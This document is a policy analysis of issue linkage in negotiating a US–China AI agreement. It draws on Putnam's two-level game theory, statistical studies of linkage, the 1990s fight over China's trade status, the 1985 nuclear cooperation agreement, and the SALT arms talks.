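All the numbers in this example are invented. Zero means no agreement, and "Washington" means the administration.

An AI agreement alone is worth +4 to Washington and +3 to Beijing, so both would sign it. Washington then asks Beijing to release several political prisoners as part of the agreement. The release is worth +1 to Washington and −1 to Beijing, which brings the package to +5 and +2. Both would still sign, but the release only moves a point from Beijing to Washington and leaves the total at 7. Four such demands would take Beijing to −1, so small demands can together make Beijing reject an agreement even if it could accept any one of them.

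Suppose Washington asks instead for a written pledge that China will never use force against Taiwan, and that this is worth +2 to Washington and −10 to Beijing. Washington would now get +6, but Beijing would be at −7 and would refuse. To get Beijing to accept, Washington would have to add something that was worth more than 7 to Beijing and lowered Washington's total by less than 6. Relaxed chip controls might conceivably qualify. But this assumes that Beijing would give the pledge in exchange for something. If it would not, the −10 is misleading and nothing Washington added would help.

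The result is the same when Beijing makes the demand. If Beijing insisted on an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, and Washington valued that at −10, the whole deal would be worth −6 to Washington, and it would refuse.

In general, a package can succeed only if each party whose consent it needs gains from the whole. Adding an issue increases the total gain when one side gains more from it than the other loses, but the side that loses on that issue must still gain overall. Linkage fails when it involves something a party will not trade.

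### Bargaining abroad and at home

So far the example has treated each government as a single person. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared a national leader to someone playing at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. An agreement has to be acceptable at both. Putnam used "ratification" for any domestic decision, formal or informal, that is needed to approve an agreement or carry it out. Even an incident channel needs some ratification in this sense, because the agencies that hold the information have to be willing to share it.

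Putnam's main concept is the win-set, the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary support at home. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A win-set is smaller when voters or legislators think they would lose little without an agreement, because they are harder to satisfy. A rule that requires two-thirds of the Senate instead of half also makes the American win-set smaller.

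Suppose the AI agreement in the example needs approval from Congress and cannot pass without the votes of a group of members who value it at −1. They distrust Beijing but do not think the agreement would be a disaster. They also care about the prisoners, and would value the agreement at +1 if it included the release.

| Package | Washington | Beijing | Pivotal group in Congress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
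| AI agreement alone | +4 | +3 | −1 | Fails in Congress |
| AI agreement and prisoner release | +5 | +2 | +1 | Passes |
| AI agreement and Taiwan pledge | +6 | −7 | Makes no difference | Beijing refuses |

Here linkage makes the agreement possible. Beijing gets 2 instead of 3, but the 3 was never available because Congress would have rejected the agreement without the release. If the agreement did not need Congress's approval, the release would only make it less attractive to Beijing.

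Putnam called this kind of bargain synergistic linkage. It offers people at home something they could not have obtained by voting among themselves, without changing what they want. His main case was the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy by 1% of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices, which Congress had long resisted. The three governments did nearly everything they had promised. Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil, though nothing in the agreement made one promise depend on another.

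The Bonn deal worked because a strong minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were asking for. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed" into it, while some American officials invited foreign governments to press Washington harder on oil. Rules on AI accidents may have similar support in Beijing, since Chinese officials have their own safety worries. It is much harder to imagine a faction there that would welcome American pressure to renounce force against Taiwan.

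Putnam argued that a concession's value depends on how far it improves the chance of ratification, so a negotiator should aim it at swing voters. If Beijing released prisoners and pleased only members of Congress who already supported the agreement or would oppose it regardless, the release would gain no votes. The president can also seek votes without asking the other country for anything. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects to win their support for the Panama Canal Treaty.

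Some opposition at home can help a negotiator. Carter's secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, which gave him a good reason to refuse further concessions. But if the opposition grows, the two sides' win-sets (the deals each could get ratified at home) may stop overlapping, making agreement impossible.

Putnam thought that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship could make this excuse less convincingly, because foreigners assume that their leaders can overrule opposition. Washington therefore has trouble judging whether Taiwan is really worth −10 to Beijing. Trager (2024) suggests in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that bargaining over several issues can help, because each country learns what the other will fight for and what it considers less important. Beijing agreed to lift controls on rare earths in a trade deal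 but has never ruled out using force against Taiwan, which is some evidence that its stated priorities are real.

### Demands made to kill an agreement

Some sponsors attach demands to an agreement because they expect the other government to refuse them. In Putnam's account, any change to a finished agreement counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it. An opponent can therefore try to block the agreement without voting against it, by proposing an addition that sounds reasonable at home but that he expects the foreign government to refuse.

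In the example, suppose a senator values the AI agreement at −3 and proposes the Taiwan pledge. His colleagues share the administration's values, so they would get +4 from the agreement as it stands, +6 if Beijing accepted the pledge, and nothing if it refused. They should support the pledge only if they think Beijing is more than two-thirds likely to accept, since two-thirds of 6 is 4. If they know that Beijing will refuse, they should vote the pledge down. The senator's tactic therefore depends on his colleagues either misjudging Beijing or fearing having to explain to voters why they opposed a measure to protect Taiwan.

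Not every demand that sinks an agreement has this purpose. A legislator may vote against an acceptable agreement because he expects the negotiators to come back with a better one. Putnam thought this a reasonable interpretation of Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's position on the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. Lodge wanted reservations, President Woodrow Wilson would not accept them, and the Senate rejected the treaty, so the United States stayed out of the League of Nations. Others have thought that Lodge wanted the treaty to fail all along.

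The best test of a sponsor's motive is probably whether he would vote for the agreement if the other government met his demand. Two other useful signs are whether he would accept half of what he asked for and whether he makes a new demand once the first is met. Jackson's motive is hard to judge this way, because he accepted a compromise in 1974 and then publicised terms that Moscow was bound to deny.

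Governments can also block an agreement by attaching a demand the other side is unlikely to accept. If Beijing disliked a verified limit on AI training but did not want to be blamed for refusing it, it could agree to the limit only if the United States stopped selling arms to Taiwan. An American president could do the same with a demand about Hong Kong. Putnam observed that a leader can even benefit at home from loudly rejecting a foreign offer.

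### What the statistical studies found

Researchers have tested linkage mostly in trade and military alliances. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. Farmers in both places lobbied hard for protection, but when a negotiation covered both farm and industrial goods, manufacturers who wanted export markets had a reason to lobby against them. Davis found that this linkage encouraged both Japan and Europe to open their farm markets, provided that it was built into the negotiation through an institution, which made it more believable that one part would not go ahead without the other. Davis (2003), in *Food Fights over Free Trade*, also drew on interviews with more than a hundred negotiators and politicians.

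Agriculture was only weakly linked to the other issues in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s. Schoppa, in *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's book, describes it as a side issue. Countries made great progress on tariffs for manufactured goods, while Europe refused to change its farm policy and Japan kept many of its quotas.

The political scientist Paul Poast studied military alliances in work published in 2012 and 2013. Earlier datasets recorded only the alliances that governments had signed, so nobody could tell whether linkage was also common in talks that failed. Poast searched diplomatic histories for the failures. He assembled 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power, of which 181 ended in agreement and 127 did not. He then compared negotiations in which someone offered trade cooperation with those in which nobody did, matching them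 on factors such as army size, geography and the number of countries involved.

Poast found that from 1860 to 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have left some offers out of their accounts of failed talks, however, and when he allowed for this, he put the effect at no more than 23 points. From 1815 to 1859, he found that such offers lowered the chance by 51 points, but he warned that the sample was small. He had expected no benefit in those years because European governments did not yet value free trade much. In 1816, for instance, Britain would help Spain against its rebellious colonies only if Spain opened the colonies to British trade, and Spain refused.

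These results agree with the arithmetic, since adding an issue helps when the other side wants it. But Poast found only 12 offers of trade in the whole period, so the percentages rest on very few cases. Countries discussing an alliance also start with a common interest. Neither his studies nor Davis's tested what happens when rivals add a demand about territory or human rights, which is the more likely situation in an AI negotiation between Washington and Beijing.

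### Will the other side keep its part?

A government may break a promise because it finds cheating profitable, or because it cannot win approval for the promise at home. Putnam called the second case involuntary defection. In the textile dispute, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato made Nixon a promise that he then could not keep. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed with other countries to abolish a method of calculating import duties, but Congress refused to abolish it. Congress later guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on trade agreements in the Trade Act of 1974, which also contained the Jackson–Vanik amendment. If Beijing doubts that a president can get an AI agreement through Congress, it will value the agreement less and ask for more in return.

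Linkage can make cheating less attractive. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study linkage. In this game, each player gains by cheating once, but both do better if they keep cooperating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secretly breaking an AI limit is worth 5 to a government, and the other side's cooperation on AI is worth 4. The government will cheat if it would lose only that cooperation, but it will comply if it would also lose trade benefits worth 3, because its total loss would then be 7.

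The same link can spread a breakdown from one issue to the other. Suppose the AI agreement and a trade truce each have a 90% chance of surviving any given year, and their risks of collapse are independent. If the governments keep them separate, the AI agreement has a 59% chance of lasting five years. If either one's collapse ends both, the chance falls to 35%. Linkage would have to deter much cheating to make up for the added risk. Lohmann also found conditions under which governments do better to separate domestic from international issues.

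Poast's work on alliances gives some support to the view that joining issues helps. He studied buffer states, countries caught between two rivals, whose allies are often tempted to abandon them. Buffer states with trade provisions in their alliances were invaded less often than those without, and their allies took advantage of them less often.

Domestic groups have to believe in the link too. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee examined the positions of 32 American environmental groups on trade agreements between 2002 and 2023. US negotiators had tried to win such groups over by adding environmental rules that were subject to the same dispute procedures as the trade rules. Groups with close ties to international environmental organisations tended to support these packages, because they could get information on violations and press for enforcement. Others were unconvinced. The Sierra Club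 and Friends of the Earth, for example, were reluctant to endorse the agreement with Peru.

This is a reason to prefer a prisoner release to a broader promise on human rights. Members of Congress can check whether named people have left prison, though not whether the police will arrest others the next month. A promise to end forced labour in Xinjiang would be far harder for them to check, so it might win few votes even if Beijing made it.

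### Drezner on Trump's use of linkage

The political scientist Daniel Drezner returned to this literature in May 2026 because Trump had called the Taiwan arms package a "negotiating chip". In *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage* (2026), he writes that most American administrations since the Second World War preferred to negotiate issues separately, each under its own institutions and norms. He thinks this was right where those institutions and norms seemed to work. Nixon's administration was an exception, and in Drezner's view Trump is another, since he has always cared most about Chinese purchases of American goods and has been willing to give way on human rights or security.

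Drezner thinks tactical linkage can make sense when one country has leverage over another on many subjects, and gives the example of Trump using security guarantees to get economic concessions from American allies. He objects to using it without limit. China is a less suitable target than an ally that depends on American protection, because it has its own leverage in rare earths and can respond with linkage of its own.

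Drezner's case for separate negotiations is harder to apply to AI, because the US–China dialogue began only in September 2026 and the two governments have not had time to build institutions or habits that a president would hesitate to disturb.

Trump's approach also shows a limit of the arithmetic, which counts only the parties whose consent a package needs. If he delayed arms for Taiwan and Xi bought more soybeans and aircraft, both might gain, and by that measure the linkage would have worked. Taiwan would bear much of the harm, but the package doesn't need its government's consent.

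## Congress's conditions on trade and nuclear cooperation with China, 1980–2000

Congress has twice set conditions on dealings with China and kept them in place for years. In one case, members tried to use China's access to the American market to improve human rights there. In the other, Congress held up sales of nuclear reactors until the president could certify that China was not helping other countries build nuclear weapons. The reactor case is more like an AI-only agreement, because Congress added its conditions after the two governments had signed a technical agreement on one subject.

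### From a routine waiver to a yearly fight

China regained most-favoured-nation (MFN) tariffs in 1980, under a presidential waiver of the Jackson–Vanik amendment. The amendment's emigration requirement caused little trouble. When President Carter raised the subject in 1979, Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, reportedly asked whether he would like ten million Chinese emigrants. *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* (Dumbaugh 1998), a history written for Congress, describes the waiver's yearly renewals in the 1980s as nearly automatic.

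On June 4, 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more, while clearing pro-democracy demonstrators from central Beijing and Tiananmen Square. Three days earlier, President George H. W. Bush had recommended extending China's most-favored-nation (MFN) trade status for another year, and no member of Congress introduced a resolution to block the extension. Bush suspended arms sales and military visits on June 5. Two weeks later he suspended high-level contacts and told American representatives at the international lending banks to try to delay new loans to China.

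Congress wrote sanctions into law in February 1990. The law stopped exports of weapons, satellites and police equipment to China, nuclear cooperation, further loosening of export controls, and support from two agencies that promote American business abroad. It let the president waive the sanctions, and Bush and his successor, Bill Clinton, did so case by case.

By then, members were angry with Bush as well as with Beijing. In December 1989 they learned that his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had secretly gone to Beijing in July, despite Bush's own ban on such visits. Bush also vetoed a bill to protect Chinese students in the United States, then gave them much the same protection by executive order. The yearly renewal of the MFN waiver gave members a way to regain influence over China policy.

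### The bills and the vetoes of 1992

Members of Congress used two kinds of measure. A resolution of disapproval would have ended China's MFN status at once, while a conditions bill would have kept it in place but required Beijing to improve before the next renewal. Dumbaugh is the source for the votes below.

| Year | House vote on ending MFN status | Bills to add conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Passed, 247–174 | House passed, 384–30; no Senate vote |
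| 1991 | Passed, 223–204 | House passed, 313–112; Senate passed, 55–44; House passed compromise text, 409–21 |
| 1992, first bill | – | Senate passed compromise text, 59–39; Bush vetoed it on March 2; vote to override: House 357–61, Senate 60–38 |
| 1992, second bill | Passed, 258–135 | House passed, 339–62; Senate passed by voice; Bush vetoed it on September 28; vote to override: House 345–74, Senate 59–40 |
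| 1993 | Rejected, 105–318 | No vote |
| 1994 | Rejected, 75–356 | House rejected, 158–270 |
| 1996 | Rejected, 141–286 | – |
| 1997 | Rejected, 173–259 | – |
| 1998 | Rejected, 166–264 | – |

The Senate never passed a resolution to end China's MFN status. It also failed to override Bush's vetoes of bills setting conditions on that status, falling six votes short of the required two-thirds in March 1992 and seven short in October.

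The list of demands grew as members sought support for the bills. In 1990 the House asked Beijing to free political prisoners, allow more political freedom and end religious persecution. The following year it added demands on missile sales, nuclear exports, forced abortion, Tibet and Hong Kong, and told China to stop opposing Taiwan's entry into the world trade system. Senators added demands about Chinese aid to Cuba and, at Joe Biden's request, missile transfers to Syria or Iran. In 1992 a House committee asked for help finding American servicemen missing from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Beijing might have met some of these demands, but together they covered most of its foreign and domestic policy.

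Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, argued that renewing MFN status with conditions would amount to withdrawing it, because American interests would then depend on what the Chinese government did next. He and others also warned that higher tariffs would hurt the people in China most open to reform, including private businesses on the southern coast. The sponsors of the second 1992 bill tried to avoid this harm by limiting the penalty to goods from state-owned enterprises, but critics doubted that customs officers could identify those goods.

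Congress won concessions from Bush without passing a law. In 1991 he needed enough senators to sustain a veto, so he promised them action on specific complaints. His administration investigated Chinese trade practices and exports made with prison labour, and for the first time actively supported Taiwan's entry into the trade system. By mid-1992 Beijing had signed an agreement on intellectual property, lifted some trade barriers and agreed not to transfer two types of missile to the Middle East. It did much less on human rights. Dumbaugh notes that Chinese leaders repeatedly failed to make gestures that would have helped Bush defend them, such as freeing some of the Tiananmen demonstrators.

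Some members probably voted against China partly to oppose Bush, a Republican president facing a Democratic Congress. In 1992, 258 representatives voted to end China's MFN status. Only 75 did so in 1994, after Clinton had adopted nearly the same policy as Bush, though China had not become much freer.

### Clinton's order of May 1993

As a candidate, Clinton urged Bush to sign the second conditions bill. According to Dui Hua, a foundation that works on behalf of Chinese political prisoners, many people expected Clinton to sign such a bill once he took office. He instead issued an executive order, which suited him better because he could change it without asking Congress. Representative Nancy Pelosi and Senator George Mitchell, who had reintroduced their bills that April, endorsed the order and dropped the bills.

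On May 28, 1993, Clinton signed *Executive Order 12850*, which extended China's most-favoured-nation (MFN) trade status for a year and tied its renewal in 1994 to seven conditions on emigration, prison labour and human rights. He dropped most of the conditions Congress had proposed and directed officials to pursue trade practices and weapons proliferation by other means.

Secretary of State Warren Christopher could not recommend renewal unless he found that it would promote free emigration and that China was complying with an agreement on prison labour. He also had to decide whether China had made "overall, significant progress" on five other points. The order did not define that phrase or set a minimum for any of the five.

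The results in the table come mostly from Clinton's own account in the White House's *President Clinton Press Conference on Human Rights in China, 1994* (1994). The Red Cross entry comes from Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1995* (1995).

| Condition | Position in May 1994 |
|---|---|
| Renewal would promote free emigration | China had resolved all outstanding emigration cases |
| Compliance with the 1992 agreement on goods made by prisoners | The two governments had agreed on a procedure and deadlines for settling disputes |
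| Steps towards adhering to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Beijing had explicitly declared its adherence |
| Releasing and accounting for people held for peaceful expression | Beijing had freed some important dissidents and given its first information on Tibetan prisoners, but arrests continued |
| Humane treatment of prisoners, for example by admitting outside organisations to prisons | Talks with the Red Cross had stopped in April |
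| Protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage | Repression continued |
| Allowing foreign radio and television broadcasts | Talks on Chinese jamming of the Voice of America continued |

Beijing came closest to meeting the two firm conditions, which were also the narrowest. Even Clinton's summary may have overstated its progress on the rest. Amnesty International, which took no position on linking trade to human rights, found virtually no substantive progress in the areas the order covered.

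On May 26, 1994, Clinton announced that he agreed with Christopher's finding of no overall significant progress on human rights. He renewed China's MFN status anyway and separated future renewals from human rights, saying that "we have reached the end of the usefulness of that policy". He kept the post-Tiananmen sanctions and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition. He also promised more American broadcasting, more support for human rights groups and a voluntary code of conduct for American companies in China. The Jackson–Vanik emigration test stayed in force because only Congress could repeal it. In August the House endorsed his decision by 280 votes to 152.

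### Why the threat failed

Beijing had good reasons to doubt that Clinton would carry out his threat to withdraw MFN status. Withdrawal would have raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from about 7.5% to about 45%. But the United States sold China more than $8 billion of goods a year, and Beijing could have retaliated against those sales. Clinton said they supported over 150,000 American jobs. He also cited North Korea's nuclear programme, on which he wanted China's help. The GAO, Congress's audit office, warned in 1994 that refusing to renew MFN status could damage American security and foreign policy as well as trade. It could not say how renewing without progress would affect the credibility of later American initiatives.

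The Clinton administration had begun to retreat long before the deadline. Relations worsened over the summer of 1993, when Washington found that China had transferred missile technology to Pakistan. By September, Clinton's officials were reconsidering the policy, partly because they feared he would be unable to renew China's MFN status the following year. The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Confusion in U.S. China Policy*, a conservative critique from April 1994, faulted Clinton for wanting both to trade with China and to use that trade as political leverage.

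Chinese police seem to have noticed that American support for the conditions was fading. Human Rights Watch reported that they stepped up their moves against dissidents from the beginning of March 1994, when the decline in support was clear, and arrested at least nineteen peaceful activists between March and December. It also reported that when Christopher visited Beijing in March to press for faster progress, the authorities sent Wang Dan, a student leader of 1989, on what they called a "vacation" outside the city.

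The United States was also acting alone. In November 1993, while Clinton was giving President Jiang Zemin a list of human rights concerns in Seattle, German Chancellor Helmut Kohl was in Beijing with business leaders to sign contracts worth $3.5 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *China Knew U.S. Political Bottom Line* reports that the Chinese government used such deals to show that it could buy from other countries. China also cultivated members of Congress, 61 of whom visited between June 1993 and May 1994, compared with 11 in all of 1992.

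Scholars disagree about how much American business influenced Clinton's decision to separate trade from human rights. The political scientist Chi-hung Wei argues that a coalition in favour of MFN status persuaded him. Shaw (2001), in a doctoral thesis, attributes both the original link and the decision to drop it largely to domestic political calculation. But Goldman (1995), in *Managing Policy Toward China Under Clinton*, concluded that specific business pressure did not cause the reversal. He relied partly on confidential interviews with officials and congressional staff, who had some reason to play down lobbying. He did find that attitudes had shifted among people concerned with commerce, human rights and security. His account and Wei's may therefore be closer than they look, since a president can change his mind about the value of trade without pressure from any one company.

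Clinton blamed Beijing's resistance more than his own threat. He told reporters that China was going through a tense change of leadership, and that its leaders were reluctant to do even the right thing if an outside power seemed to have forced them. Kissinger had said much the same about Moscow twenty years earlier. *Engaging a State that Resists Sanctions Pressure*, a later study of the episode, also treats China as a state that does not readily give in to sanctions. Clinton's explanation suited him, since it implied that a firmer president would have done no better.

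No one can fully test these explanations, because Clinton never imposed the tariffs. The arrests of March 1994 are the best evidence that a more believable threat might have achieved more, at least for individual dissidents. Beijing also settled the emigration cases and agreed on a procedure for prison labour, so it was willing to make some concessions. But probably no tariff would have changed its policy on Tibet or organised opposition, because the Communist Party saw both as threats to its rule.

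### Prisoners and other concessions

Beijing freed some people while the yearly review of China's MFN status was under way. It announced the release of 211 detainees in May 1990, two weeks before Bush renewed that status, and the next month it let the physicist Fang Lizhi leave the American embassy, where he had sheltered for a year. In a report to Congress, Clinton (1993), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, named twelve more prisoners China had released, among them Wang Dan and the labour activist Han Dongfang, along with some Catholic clergy. China had also publicly accepted that other countries could discuss its human rights policies, and had received delegations on the subject from France, Australia, Britain and Germany.

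These gains were real for the people concerned, but China could easily reverse them. When Han tried to return to China in 1993, officials expelled him. China released Wei Jingsheng, its best-known dissident, that September, six months before the end of his fifteen-year sentence, but police detained him again the following spring.

Some prisoner releases had little to do with tariffs. China released Wei days before the vote on whether Beijing would host the 2000 Olympics, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1994* (1994) describes such releases as attempts to manipulate world opinion. The releases continued after Clinton withdrew his threat. China sent Wei to the United States in November 1997, shortly after Jiang's state visit to Washington, and sent Wang Dan in April 1998, two months before Clinton went to Beijing. Summits that Beijing wanted were apparently about as effective in securing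 releases as the threat of a tariff it did not expect to pay.

### Permanent trade status and a commission

Congress continued the yearly vote for six more years but no longer came close to passing anything. Members turned to narrower measures, such as bills against imports from companies owned by the Chinese military. Pregelj (2001), in *Most-Favored-Nation Status of the People's Republic of China*, notes that Congress had by then considered both withdrawing China's status completely and making it permanent.

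China's negotiations to join the World Trade Organization persuaded Congress to end the yearly review. WTO members must charge one another normal tariffs without yearly conditions. If Congress had kept the review, Beijing could have withheld market access from American companies, as Russia threatened to do in 2012. In 1997 William Roth, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, said he would support permanent normal trade status if China joined on commercially sound terms, according to NBR, a research organisation that works on Asia. The House voted for it by 237 to 197 in May 2000, and the Senate by 83 to 15 in September. The change took effect in January 2002, just after China joined.

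The law also created the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. Representatives Sander Levin, a Democrat, and Doug Bereuter, a Republican, proposed it to win over colleagues who were uneasy about giving up the yearly vote. It has seats for nine senators, nine representatives and five officials chosen by the president. It holds hearings, reports every year on human rights and the rule of law in China, and keeps a list of political prisoners. In Putnam's terms, the sponsors sought votes at home without asking Beijing to ratify anything. But the commission cannot raise a tariff or stop an agreement, so members who disliked what they heard at a hearing would have to pass a new law to act on it.

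### The nuclear cooperation agreement of 1985

American companies need an agreement between governments before they can export reactors or nuclear fuel. US and Chinese officials began negotiating one in 1981, and President Reagan watched them initial it in Beijing in April 1984. The next month Senator Alan Cranston reported that Chinese technicians were at a suspected nuclear weapons site in Pakistan. The administration spent another year asking Beijing to clarify its policy, and the two governments signed the agreement in July 1985.

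China's assurances were weak in two respects. Reagan's arms control director told him that China had "adamantly refused" to accept international inspections of the equipment it bought. China also declined to put its promises on weapons in writing. *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007) recounts Representative Edward Markey's complaint that an American ambassador had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy and that Chinese officials had reportedly nodded. Kissinger's letter to Jackson on Soviet emigration had rested on a similar arrangement.

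Senator John Glenn wanted to require checks as strict as international inspections, but the administration opposed him. Congress instead approved the agreement with conditions, by voice vote in the Senate and by 307 to 112 in the House, and Reagan signed the resolution on December 16, 1985. Before any exports, the president had to certify that:

- the arrangements for visits and exchanges of information would effectively ensure that China used American supplies only for peaceful purposes;
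- China had given further information about its policies on the spread of nuclear weapons, and was not in breach of the US law that bars nuclear exports to countries that help others acquire them;
- an American promise to look favourably on Chinese requests to reprocess fuel would not bind the United States to approve them.

The president also had to send Congress a report on China's record, then wait until Congress had been in session for 30 days. The nuclear cooperation agreement formally entered into force on December 30, 1985, but nothing could be exported under it. Neither Reagan nor Bush ever issued the certifications.

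### What delayed it until 1998

After the killings of 1989, Markey proposed barring nuclear exports until the president certified that human rights in China had "significantly improved". Congress adopted a weaker measure. The 1990 sanctions law suspended nuclear cooperation until the president made the 1985 certifications, certified that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping any country without nuclear weapons to get them, and reported either that China had made progress on political reform or that ending the suspension was in the US national interest.

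The only human rights condition had an alternative that did not depend on human rights, so Beijing had almost no incentive to reform. Clinton used the alternative in January 1998, when he made the weapons certifications and reported that resuming cooperation was in the national interest. He did not claim that China had reformed in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Clinton, 1998).

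China's nuclear exports explain most of the delay. No human rights condition applied during the more than three years between the first conditions and the 1989 killings in Beijing. Clinton told Congress in his report that Washington had held back because of continuing questions about Chinese contacts with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. China's nuclear cooperation with Iran was a further worry. The killings must have made it harder for Bush to do Beijing a favour, and the crisis of 1995–96, when China fired missiles near Taiwan, cannot have helped Clinton. But even without these events, a president would have had difficulty signing the certification on weapons. As late as 1996, Washington was deciding whether to punish China for selling 5,000 ring magnets, parts used in enriching uranium, to a Pakistani laboratory.

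In May 1996 Beijing made a new promise about its nuclear exports, and in September 1997 it issued regulations to control them. The next month it joined an international committee of nuclear exporters and promised in a confidential letter to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. Jiang was then about to make the first formal Chinese summit visit to the United States in twelve years, and Clinton's officials wanted the nuclear agreement as its centrepiece. American reactor makers lobbied Congress to let them compete for a Chinese market worth up to $50 billion.

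Sixty-two members of Congress had asked Clinton not to certify, and the House voted 393 to 29 to lengthen the review from 30 days to 120, but that provision did not become law in time. The review ended on March 18, 1998, without legislation to stop the agreement. A dispute over whether China might pass American technology on to other countries held up some licences for several more years. Kan and Holt date the first big reactor contract, for Westinghouse, to July 2007.

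Both countries could tolerate the delay, during which China bought French reactors and American companies lost business. An agreement to limit AI training could not survive such a delay, or the sixteen years that the Soviet emigration law took. Most of the delay came from conditions on nuclear technology, the subject of the agreement itself. Congress could similarly delay an AI agreement without mentioning Taiwan or Xinjiang, for example by requiring the president to certify that no Chinese company was supplying dangerous models to Iran.

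China also conceded more on nuclear exports than on human rights, perhaps because other supplier countries wanted the same controls and an export regulation did not threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It is hard to know how much the promise of American reactors contributed, since China had other reasons to join the international system, including the risk of American sanctions over Pakistan.

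## Arms agreements limited to one issue: from SALT to the Iran deal, 1972–2018

Arms agreements are a closer comparison for a limit on AI than tariffs or reactor sales, because each country accepts restraint in order to restrain the other. American presidents have usually tried to keep them separate from other disputes. Those disputes can still disrupt an agreement during negotiations, while legislators are deciding whether to approve it, or years later, when one government is angry enough with the other to stop cooperating.

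### SALT I and the mining of Haiphong

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. By the spring of 1972 they had nearly finished a treaty to restrict missile defences and a five-year agreement to freeze launchers for long-range missiles. Nixon planned to sign both in Moscow in May.

The Vietnam War almost prevented Nixon's 1972 trip to Moscow. North Vietnam, which Moscow armed, launched a large offensive on March 30. American bombers struck back in April and accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). On May 8, two weeks before the summit, Nixon announced that he was mining Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV* titles its chapter on those weeks "Summit in the Balance".

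Brezhnev still received Nixon on schedule. He had other reasons to want the meeting, because the West German parliament was about to vote on a treaty with Moscow and Nixon had visited Beijing in February. On May 24, at a country house outside Moscow, Soviet leaders berated Nixon about Vietnam for about three hours. Kissinger then returned to the city and resumed the missile talks at 1:15 in the morning. He wrote in his memoirs, as quoted by the Nixon Library, that he was "not eager" to do so after "the brutal Vietnam discussion". Nixon and Brezhnev signed the missile agreements on May 26.

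In a history written for the State Department, Noring, Mabon and colleagues (1985) discuss the summit's origins in terms of American pressure, linkage and growing Soviet receptivity. But in May 1972 Moscow was the side with a grievance, and it chose to keep missiles separate from Vietnam. Beijing would face a similar choice if Trump approved the Taiwan arms package after signing an AI agreement. The choice would probably be harder for Beijing because it regards Taiwan as its own territory, whereas Moscow regarded North Vietnam as an ally.

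The Senate approved the missile-defence treaty by 88 votes to 2. Senator Jackson added a statement to the law approving the freeze, asking that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. His demand concerned only missiles, although within days he proposed tying Soviet trade to emigration. One likely reason he didn't tie the freeze to emigration too is that blocking it would have left Moscow free to build more missiles.

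### SALT II and the disputes that overtook it

Negotiations on a longer treaty, SALT II, began in November 1972, and Carter took them over in January 1977. He wanted both to criticise Soviet repression and to sign an arms treaty, and he told reporters in his first weeks that he could keep the two separate. He also wrote to Sakharov, the dissident who had backed Jackson. The Federation of American Scientists (1978) reported that the letter particularly outraged Soviet officials, who thought arms limitation had a special place in détente.

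In July 1978 a Soviet court put Sharansky on trial. Carter responded by blocking the sale of a computer to the news agency Tass and cancelling some official visits. Apparently to protect the arms treaty, he still sent Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to Geneva for talks with Gromyko as planned.

A war in the Horn of Africa was harder to keep out of the SALT II talks. In July 1977, Somalia invaded Ethiopia's Ogaden region. Moscow, which had armed Somalia, changed sides and sent weapons to Ethiopia, while Cuba sent more than 10,000 troops. The National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980* describes a January 1978 meeting where Carter warned Boris Ponomarev, a senior Soviet official, that Moscow risked a confrontation.

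Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, thought the war in Ethiopia would damage SALT whatever Carter's policy was. He argued in a memorandum to Carter that to pretend linkage did not exist was "simply to evade reality". He expected Soviet conduct to strengthen the American right and make a flexible foreign policy harder. Neither government had made the treaty depend on Ethiopia, but senators could when they voted. In Putnam's terms, the Soviet intervention was shrinking the American win-set.

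Brzezinski later wrote that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". RealClearHistory's *Soviet Involvement in This Crisis True End of Detente* (2019) argues that for Carter and Brzezinski, détente ended with the Ogaden War, not in Afghanistan. Woodroofe, in *Buried in the Sands of the Ogaden*, also treats the war as a turning point and asks why détente survived Vietnam but faltered in East Africa.

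Brzezinski's remark makes more sense as a claim about American opinion, because the dates do not support a literal reading. Somalia withdrew in March 1978, and Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II fifteen months later, on June 18, 1979. The two governments also cooperated a little during the war. In a transcript held by the National Security Archive, a participant on the Soviet side recalls working with Vance to stop Ethiopian troops from crossing into Somalia, and calls it "a real achievement". Brzezinski had also lost an argument with Vance over sending an aircraft carrier to the region, so he had some motive to blame the loss of the treaty on a weak response.

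SALT II limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, with the limit later falling to 2,250. Carter needed 67 senators to approve the treaty and may never have had their votes. Many opponents objected to its terms, especially the large missiles it let the Soviet Union keep, and doubted that the United States could detect cheating.

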